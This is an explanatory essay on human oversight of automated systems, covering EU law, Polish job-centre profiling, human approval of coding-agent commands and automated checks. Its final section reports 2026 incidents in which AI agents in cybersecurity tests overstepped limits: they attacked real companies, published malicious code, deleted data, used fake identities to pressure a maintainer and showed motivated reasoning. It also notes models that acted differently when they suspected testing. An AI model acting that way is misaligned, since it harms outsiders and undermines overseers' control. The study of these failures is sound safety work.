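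The 2026 regulation did not change the text of Article 14, but it made two related changes. Organisations originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The European Commission can now limit particular requirements for some products if other EU safety law already gives equivalent protection.

Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do, but it sets no minimum for the share of errors they must catch. People who are free to reject a failing system's answers may still accept many of them, as in the heart-sound experiment. Awareness of automation bias may not help much. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that the law should require organisations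 to keep assessing whether human control works, because oversight that fails could leave the people affected worse off.

### Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, software in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups, or profiles, although on paper officials had the final say. The profile determined what help a person could receive. People in profile I could get help finding a vacancy and a few other services. Those in profile II had access to the widest range of services, such as training and subsidised jobs, while those in profile III had no right to the regular programmes.

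The software used 24 questions. It took eight of the answers from existing records, and a caseworker entered the rest during an interview, choosing from fixed lists. Each answer earned points, and a formula turned the points into a recommended profile. HIIG reports that 2 percent of unemployed people were in profile I, 65 percent in profile II and 33 percent in profile III. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* notes that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely than others to end up in profile III.

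Caseworkers could reject the recommendation but did so in fewer than 4 percent of cases. One likely reason is that they had to justify changing the software's choice but not accepting it. *How Context Matters*, a study of how caseworkers oversaw the system, identifies four kinds of influence on them: policy, their organisation, their professional background and the technology itself. Earlier research had focused on the mental limits that lead people to rely too much on machines. If working conditions matter as well, warning caseworkers about automation bias would have addressed only part of the problem.

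The low figure does not show how many mistakes the caseworkers missed. If 20 percent of the profiles were wrong, they corrected at most a fifth of the errors, even if every change they made was right, but if only 4 percent were wrong, they could have corrected nearly all of them. Nobody can know how many were wrong, because there was no independent measure of the right profile. Under the law, the help was supposed to suit the person's needs, but the labour ministry had tuned the formula to put about 20 percent of people in profile I, 60 percent in profile II and 20 percent in profile III, and it made no statistical estimate of anyone's chances of finding work.

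In 2015 the ministry quietly changed the target shares to 15, 70 and 15 percent. It estimated that this would affect the classification of more than 10 percent of unemployed people, or hundreds of thousands. That was more than twice the share whose profiles caseworkers changed. The ministry also kept the formula secret until a court ruled that it was public information, so the officials who were supposed to check the results had little way of knowing how the formula produced them.

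Counting overrides also misses some of the control caseworkers had. They sometimes chose their answers to make the software produce the profile they wanted. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how the system, which was meant to standardise decisions, required caseworkers to make many judgments about people without legal rules to guide them. Steering the answers may have helped some people whom the formula would have treated badly. But caseworkers who did this recorded no override and gave no reason, so nobody could check whether the change was fair.

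In an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44 percent of Polish job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent said it should change. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal on different grounds, mainly because parliament had not specified in a statute which personal data the system could use. The tribunal agreed in 2018, which led the government to withdraw profiling the following year. If parliament had passed such a statute, the system might have survived with the same formula and the same rate of overrides.

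Article 22 might well cover such a system today under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, because the software's recommendation nearly always determined the result. The AI Act might not cover it, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and Polish officials had set the points themselves.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents on the human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasised that officials could use their own discretion, and seven required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

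One problem with rules that require officials to review automated decisions is that they assume abilities most people lack. Organisations often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. In one study that Green cites, police in London thought live facial recognition matches were correct three times as often as they actually were.

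The other flaw is that a promise of human oversight makes a poor system look acceptable. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the score, so it relied on judges' discretion. It then upheld the defendant's sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, since a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and there is no reason to use one that may not change any.

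Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before adopting it. The agency would first have to show that the algorithm suits the decision. The proposal would rule out some uses, and the more a decision depends on weighing individual circumstances, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. If the agency plans to have people oversee the algorithm, it would also need evidence that they are able to. Developers would test this in experiments, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the professionals who would use the system. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green models the proposal on a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

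In Poland, this procedure would have forced the ministry to reveal before launch that it had tuned the formula to fixed shares. It would also have raised the question of what caseworkers were supposed to check the profiles against.

Tests before launch cannot reveal every fault. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County caught errors caused by a technical failure that nobody had planned for, and an agency that dropped human review because it did poorly in a trial would lose that protection. Reviewers also change over time, as when radiologists rejected fewer and fewer of an AI's warnings, so Green recommends continued monitoring. His proposal also leaves many decisions to people alone until experiments show that an algorithm helps, which is a drawback when people do the task badly, as most of the bail judges did.

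### Reasons for a human decision that do not depend on accuracy

Even if reviewers don't make decisions more accurate, people may have a claim to a human decision. Reuben Binns, whose work Green cites, argues that treating people justly as individuals requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context. An algorithm can respond only to differences that its designers anticipated. In the Polish questionnaire, the software accepted only one of 22 possible answers for a person's main obstacle to finding work. A caseworker can immediately see that someone who looks after a sick parent and lives in a village without a bus has two obstacles, each of which makes the other worse.

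People who receive an unfavourable decision also need someone who can explain it, listen to their reply and change the result. Article 22 of the GDPR provides for this by letting people give their side and contest an automated decision. Some people also find it degrading to have a machine judge them, whatever the outcome.

None of these reasons supports token review, because an official who approves a recommendation without reading the file has not considered the applicant as an individual and cannot explain the decision.

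If the purpose of human review is to let people get an explanation and appeal, thorough review of a few cases may work better than brief review of all of them. Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 automated decisions a year and has 500 hours of staff time to review them. If staff review every case, they have three minutes for each. If they review only the 500 cases where someone requests it, they have an hour for each, which is long enough to hear a person out. The drawback, as Green says of rights to human intervention in general, is that people have to act after the decision has harmed them, and many do not know how or cannot afford to. The office would therefore still need to check some of the refusals that nobody contests.

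According to Green, the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against a general right to a human decision. Human decisions can be slower and less accurate, and some applicants would prefer an automated one. If the right belongs to the person affected, they should be able to waive it, as the GDPR allows with explicit consent. But such consent means little when the only alternative is to go without a loan.

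### Blame for a system the reviewer could not control

Naming a human reviewer also affects who takes the blame when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes operators of automated systems as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a nominal controller takes the blame for a failure, even one they had little power to prevent, and this protects the system and the organisations that built or chose it.

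Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the technology blamed its users. The police chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, but he blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

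The investigators had some control, as Green accepts, because they could have checked the match more thoroughly. But careful checking could not have made such a system safe. Out of 100 matches, 96 would be wrong. A detective who threw out 90 percent of those and kept all four right ones would still be left with about ten wrong matches. Most of the remaining suspects would be innocent, even though the detective would have caught a much larger share of the errors than the doctors or car buyers in the experiments did. The people who chose the system therefore bear more of the responsibility than the person who used it.

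Fear of blame can also make review worse. The EDPS notes that operators may leave an output alone because they worry about the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. Suppose a caseworker thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a profile is wrong and knows which one should replace it. Changing it gives the unemployed person a better chance of having the right profile. But if a mistaken change would cause the caseworker twice as much trouble as a mistaken acceptance, the caseworker is safer leaving the profile alone unless the chance of an error is above two-thirds. Requiring officials to justify changes but not acceptances also encourages them to leave outputs alone.

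Sometimes the supposed overseers have no power over the system they oversee. In 2020 Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to set school-leavers' grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

The GDPR makes the organisation that decides how to use personal data, the "controller", legally responsible for following its rules. As the CJEU stressed in the SCHUFA case, the controller must also be able to demonstrate that it follows them. A bank or job centre would have to show that the employee who approved a decision had the information and the power to decide otherwise, and cannot meet its duty just by naming that employee.

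## Programmers who approve an AI agent's commands

Unlike a caseworker or loan officer, who reviews one person's file at a time, a programmer who supervises an AI agent may have to approve or reject dozens or hundreds of commands a day, often in the middle of other work. Nearly all of these commands are safe.

### Why coding agents asked first

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs tests and issues commands to a computer to finish a programming task. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is one example. Until August 2026, by default, it stopped before changing a file or running most commands, showed the user the proposed action and waited for a yes or no. Programmers call this request a permission prompt.

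Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the setting in which users approve commands as "purposefully conservative". A single command can delete a folder, publish confidential code or alter a database that a company's customers are using. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company has logged cases in which one agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted shared copies of code, and another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. An approval request gives the user a chance to stop such a command before it runs.

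Programmers who have to approve an AI agent's commands can't start a long task and walk away. They also get tired of answering, and their attention declines as requests pile up, which is called approval fatigue.

### How users answered the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. As with the Polish caseworkers, this figure alone does not show how carefully users checked the prompts.

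The steps users took to avoid the prompts are better evidence that many no longer wanted to read them. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5 percent who allowed every command and another 43 percent who allowed anything run through a tool such as Python. These two permissions are almost equivalent, since a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

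OpenAI found the same habit among internal users of its agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that "a sizable minority" of them allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always let Codex start another copy of itself that never asked for permission.

Researchers outside these companies have found similar behaviour. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, probably an underestimate because the answers were self-reported. One interviewee said that constant approval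 defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Some users have had their files harmed after switching the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they do not show how often automatic approval causes harm.

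### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To find out how many dangerous commands people stop, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers did programming work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, but they never ran the command.

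The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the commands (143 of 1,053). An automated check, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's commands, blocked 89 percent of the same commands (937). The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate did not change with session length.

The testers were not working on their own code. Someone who approves a deletion in a temporary test environment loses nothing, and may reasonably assume that the people running the study have made it safe. A programmer at work has more to lose and knows which folders matter. The decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue, but unless the planted command appeared at a random point, part of the decline could have another cause, since testers who reached 50 prompts quickly may have been the ones who clicked without reading from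 the start.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether people become more careful after a near miss. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits if customers let agents run for longer. Willison (2026) is a software developer whose blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, has the same title as Anthropic's. He accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour, but he points out that the check still missed 11 percent of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

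These limits make 13.6 percent an uncertain estimate for programmers at work, but they would have to account for a very large gap to reverse the comparison. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the check allowed. If a tester and the check had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the check alone. The testers added almost nothing because they were no better at catching the commands that the check missed.

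### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, when users chose whether to approve commands manually or leave that to the automated check. An AI model graded each session for how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of sessions with the automated check.

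This comparison is weaker than the experiment because it includes only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions with the automated check and 10,000 without it, and 24 in each group contained serious harm. The two groups would be equally safe. But if the safety systems flagged all the harmful sessions, plus enough harmless ones to bring the totals to 1,000 with the check and 381 without it, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 2.4 and 6.3 percent. Users who chose the automated check may also have had different tasks or more experience. The result is consistent with the experiment but adds little to it.

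### What the prompts would have to prevent

The override condition also applies to permission prompts, where a false override is a needless refusal of a safe command. Real users refused 3 percent of prompts, and since nearly all commands are safe, their false override rate can hardly have been higher than that. Assume that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that users catch 13.6 percent of those, as the testers did. If a missed danger costs *M* and a needless refusal costs *F*, then, leaving aside reading time, the prompts pay off only when

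*M*/*F* > (0.999/0.001) × (0.03/0.136) ≈ 220.

Users would refuse about 220 safe commands for every dangerous one they stopped. The table repeats the calculation for different reviewers. The automated check's false override rate comes from an earlier Anthropic test on 10,000 real actions from its employees.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False override rate | Needless refusals per danger stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
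| People, early in a session | 17% | 3% | 176 |
| People, on average | 13.6% | 3% | 220 |
| People, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 3% | 599 |
| Automated check | 89% | 0.4% | 4.5 |

Whether a missed danger is 220 times as bad as a needless refusal depends on the command. If a refusal takes a minute to deal with, because the user has to explain it and the agent has to try something else, 220 refusals take less than four hours. Restoring a customer database could easily take longer than that, but restoring a file from yesterday's backup would not.

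Reading the prompts adds more time than the refusals do. In an experiment described below, people took 142 seconds to answer 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. At that pace, 1,000 prompts take 2.2 hours, and stopping one dangerous command takes about 16 hours of reading. Including the refusals, the total would be about 20 hours of work for each dangerous command stopped. A company might accept that to protect its live systems, but someone building a personal website probably would not. People who click without reading spend less time but stop fewer dangerous commands.

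The result is sensitive to both assumed rates. In an example from OpenAI, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 720 would have triggered an approval prompt under its old settings, and an automated reviewer refused seven. The refusals were close to one in 1,000 actions but about one in 100 prompts, because Codex asks for approval only when an action goes outside a restricted area of the computer. If one prompt in 100 concerned a real danger, the required ratio would fall from 220 to about 22. It would also fall if some of the user's refusals were useful, for instance because the user had thought of a better way to do the task.

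A better alternative weakens the case for manual approval even where the prompts would be worthwhile. Testers stopped only six of the 1,053 planted commands that the check allowed. If users adopted the check but still answered every prompt and refused 3 percent of safe commands, they would needlessly refuse about 5,300 commands for each additional dangerous one they stopped.

A human reviewer can stop more dangerous commands when asked to approve fewer commands. Suppose a programmer catches 17 percent of the dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts of a session and 5 percent in the next 50. If the dangerous commands are spread evenly, the programmer stops 11 percent of them. If a filter shows the programmer only the 50 riskiest commands, and these include 90 percent of the dangerous ones, the programmer stops about 15 percent of all the dangerous commands. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026)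 reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed model of a reviewer who gets tired, though it did not test the model on people.

### People who asked to decide each time

The reading time comes from an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The experiment's 113 participants did not work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a pass to an airport lounge.

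Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested ones and refused about 6 percent of the necessary ones. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they saw only 18 prompts, each prompt described the action in ordinary language, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused. Few programmers work in such conditions. Some of the unrequested actions were harmless enough to approve, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88 percent of this group allowed.

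Another group first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could always allow the action, always forbid it or have the assistant ask each time. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules. When the assistant asked about the unrequested actions, they approved two-thirds of them. Overall, this group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who had to approve everything.

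Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison is not fully random. Of the group's 35 members, 33 approved at least one unrequested action, although they could have refused. They also reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups did. Similarly, forecasters who adjusted a model felt more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Why people question plans more than commands

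Claude Code can also propose a plan before it starts work. Users rejected 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

A plan is easier to judge than a command because it explains in ordinary language what the agent will do, and the user knows better than anyone what the task is for. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. That line may not contain what the user needs to know. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in setup.py. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), approvers that relied on a command's text blocked both dangerous commands and harmless ones with identical wording. They blocked fewer harmless commands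 and approved fewer dangerous ones when they had evidence of what the command did in a trial run.

Rejecting a plan can also rule out a whole approach, which refusing a single command does not do. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued by another route. The programmer could not tell whether the new route complied with the refusals.

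The gap between 39 and 3 percent nevertheless exaggerates the difference in attention. *Choose a permission mode*, part of Anthropic's documentation, lists continued planning as one of the user's options, so many rejections are probably requests for a revision. Plans may also deserve rejection more often than commands. Anthropic reports no test that planted a dangerous step in a plan and counted how many users noticed it.

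In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 expert analysts use a coding agent to analyse data. At four points the analysts had two defensible options, and the agent was randomly assigned one to favour. They chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. Asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments. Following the agent was not an error, since both options were reasonable, but people who think they are directing the work may be accepting the agent's direction. Reading a plan carefully also cannot protect a user from a harmful command that the plan never mentioned.

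### The new default and what people still decide

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. By December, it was the default on every plan for sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor. The agent can read files and edit those in the current project without a review. The check examines riskier actions, using the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive but wrong. When the check blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve commands manually again.

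The check's mistakes show that a person could still contribute knowledge of what they intended. In Anthropic's earlier test, the check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user intended. In most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up" some work knows whether that includes erasing its history, while the check has to infer this from the conversation.

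Vonk had chosen auto mode months before it became the default, but notes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a default also applies to people who have never thought about it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents more broadly, because the only alternative they offer to constant prompts is often an automated reviewer that users can barely control. Claude Code users do have some control. They can write rules that forbid particular commands or always require a prompt for them, tell the reviewer which outside services to trust, and return to manual approval at any time. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

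Users can also interrupt the agent. Before the default changed, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while very experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. They seem to have stepped in when something went wrong instead of approving each step. This works only if the user can undo the mistake, which isn't possible with an email that has already been sent, and it requires someone to be watching. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

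For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the robotics company Nuro who uses auto mode for all his own coding. But when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he checks each review before it goes out.

The advice fits the override condition, because a missed danger in a live system may well do thousands of times as much harm as a needless refusal. But it is hard to reconcile with the experiment unless people review such changes much better than the testers reviewed theirs. Fewer prompts would not be enough, since the testers stopped only about one dangerous command in six even early in a session. An engineer who knows the system, expects trouble and takes time to look for it might do far better, but Anthropic's experiment did not test that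 kind of review. It also did not address the worry that an agent might pursue aims its user does not share.

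## AI agents that acted outside their tests in 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that AI agents had attacked real people and organisations during security tests. The agents were highly capable, and most of their other runs went as intended. People may therefore have a good reason to hesitate before delegating to such a system, even if they accept that it is better at the task.

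### What the agents did

In each test, a model had to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The testers had switched off the filters that normally stop models from helping with cyberattacks, to measure the most the models could do.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents, which took place in seven test runs. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a company's live database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

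UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 other runs with seven models. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took its actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious attempt, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome, and by a narrow margin.

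### What the investigators concluded about the cause

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September, it still considered the configuration error the immediate cause, but had concluded that the error exposed two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

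Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it thinks leaving some exercises out of Mythos 5's training likely contributed. Those exercises rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. Weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazier, and employees found the version trained without them much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

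UK AISI concluded that the agents took these actions to complete the task. It said several factors contributed, including the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task, open internet access, and the lack of live monitoring or explicit instructions about what was off limits. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

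Mythos 5's attack on the software project probably can't be explained just by a belief that it was in a simulation, because better information did not stop it in later tests. For UK AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They added up to 16 notes to the model's summary of its earlier work, stating or suggesting, for instance, that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With all 16 notes in place, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section saying not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

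Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", which closely matches Anthropic's account. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its own incident one piece at a time. They judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised only about 1 percent as real.

The replays began partway through an attack, which may have encouraged the model to carry on. They were also simulations, so the model was right if it treated its targets as fake. Anthropic got a more reassuring result when it added a line explicitly stating that a server was on the public internet. Mythos 5 then never uploaded its software by the original route, though in 22 percent of trials it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

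### Why a good average is not enough

Anthropic's first search covered transcripts of about 141,000 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In UK AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in about one run in five. Many of Anthropic's runs may never have had an open connection, while the UK runs combined one with a very hard task. Anthropic's average is therefore a poor guide to how often agents take unauthorised action in more dangerous conditions.

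A developer also cannot measure performance in conditions it has not thought of. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. Those tests did not reveal faults this severe.

Greater capability can make matters worse when a system has the wrong aim. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The rate was 8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 60 percent for the more capable Mythos 5. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly held back because they met or expected practical obstacles, which a stronger model might overcome.

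Capability does not always have this effect, since the newer Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in only 0.3 percent of runs. However, Anthropic's newer models were also more likely to suspect that they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89 percent of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

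Some harm is also permanent. A company may be able to restore deleted records from a backup, but it cannot take back user data that someone has copied. An average error rate counts such a loss as one error, the same as a slightly inaccurate forecast.

Copies of a model can also all make the same mistake. If 1,000 caseworkers each have a 1 percent chance of misreading a new rule, about ten will misread it, and their colleagues may notice the disagreement. If 1,000 copies of one model do the work instead, with the same 1 percent chance of error, there is a 99 percent chance that none of them misread the rule and a 1 percent chance that they all do. The average is ten misreadings in both cases, but an agency that can easily correct ten may not cope with 1,000, especially if no copy disagrees with the others. All four runs in the Opus 4.7 incident attacked the same company. In the UK test, one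 agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

These are reasons for caution with particular systems and tasks. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. But it also happens outside security work. In simulated programming tasks that could not be finished without leaving a restricted area, Mythos 5 tried to leave in 59 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Calibrated resistance would mean keeping Mythos 5 away from live systems when a task may be impossible, but still letting it draft a report. People also fail badly on rare occasions, so the severe harm expected from the agent should be compared with that expected from whoever would do the work instead.

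### What one failure should teach

The forecasters who dropped a better model after seeing its ordinary errors gave those errors too much weight. One severe failure by an agent can deserve far more. A simple way to update an estimate is to treat earlier beliefs as if they came from a number of past cases, and then add the new ones:

new estimate = (earlier failures + new failures) / (earlier cases + new cases)

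Suppose a forecasting model has made 300 errors in 1,000 cases and then makes another on the next case. Its estimated error rate rises from 30 percent to about 30.07 percent. If a person doing the same job is wrong 40 percent of the time, the new error is no reason to switch to the person.

Suppose a company expects an agent to fail severely once in 1,000 runs, and is as confident of this as if it had watched 1,000 runs. If the agent then fails severely once in ten new runs, the estimate nearly doubles, from 0.1 percent to about 0.198 percent (2/1,010). The estimate would rise more if the company had begun with less evidence.

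| What the estimate rests on | Before | New evidence | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting model, 1,000 cases | 30% | 1 error in 1 case | 30.07% | Hardly any |
| Agent, worth 10,000 runs | 0.1% | 1 failure in 10 runs | 0.11% | Up by a tenth |
| Agent, worth 1,000 runs | 0.1% | 1 failure in 10 runs | 0.198% | Nearly doubled |
| Agent, worth 100 runs | 0.1% | 1 failure in 10 runs | 1% | Ten times as high |

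Doubling a small risk can reverse a decision. Suppose the agent saves $20 a run compared with paying a person, and a severe failure costs $15,000. At first, the company expects to lose $15 a run to failures, so using the agent still saves it $5. After the update, it expects to lose $29.70 a run, so paying the person is cheaper. Losing confidence in the agent after one error can therefore be correct, even if it would be a mistake with the forecasting model.

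The estimate depends as much on the number of new runs as on the failure. If the agent had failed once in 10,000 new runs rather than once in 10, the estimate would have fallen to 2/11,000, or about 0.018 percent. People who learn of a failure from the news rarely know how many uneventful runs surrounded it, so they can easily overreact. The formula also applies only if the runs are independent. Mythos 5's nine runs in the UK test were not, because some of the agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

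After the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk as "low rather than very low" and attributes the change to greater uncertainty following the disclosures.

### Keeping the right to stop a system

A company cannot yet settle its doubts about a model's aims by asking the model. Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models, and six of them frequently continued an attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. For some models, the gap between answers and behaviour was smaller when the researchers worded the question differently. Mythos 5's answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13 percent otherwise. Good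 behaviour in tests does not prove what a model's aims are either, if the model can tell that it is being tested.

In its January 2026 constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic responds to this uncertainty by asking the models not to undermine appropriate human oversight, and to put this ahead of their other aims when the two conflict. Its stated reason is that today's models may have flawed values or be mistaken.

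The argument depends on failing to stop a flawed agent costing far more than stopping a sound one by mistake. Suppose an agent with sound aims is worth $100,000 a year to a company, one with badly flawed aims would do $20 million of damage, and the company thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its agent is flawed. If nobody can stop the agent, the company can expect to gain $99,000 and lose $200,000, so it should not use the agent. If people could always stop a flawed agent in time, the company would keep the expected gain of $99,000. Stopping a sound agent by mistake for a month would cost only about $8,000.

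The ability to stop a system can therefore make it reasonable to delegate to one that nobody fully trusts. This ability becomes less valuable as people get better at verifying a model's aims. If the company could reduce the chance of a flawed agent to 0.1 percent, it would expect to gain about $80,000 even if it could not stop the agent. The ability to stop a system can also do harm when the system is right and the people are wrong, or when those in charge have bad aims. The calculations above assume that a mistaken stop only delays useful work, but stopping a system while it was protecting a hospital from an attack would do more than that.

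### Knowing when to stop it

The right to stop a system is worth little if people cannot tell when to use it. In the example, the company breaks even only if its staff stop at least 50.5 percent of flawed agents in time. If they did no better than the people who stopped about one in seven dangerous commands, the company would expect to lose about $74,000 a year.

In the UK test, the agents' unauthorised activity was much harder to detect than to stop. It began on 25 July. On 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert. Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the company found the incidents only when it searched old transcripts. One incident happened in January and came to light in August.

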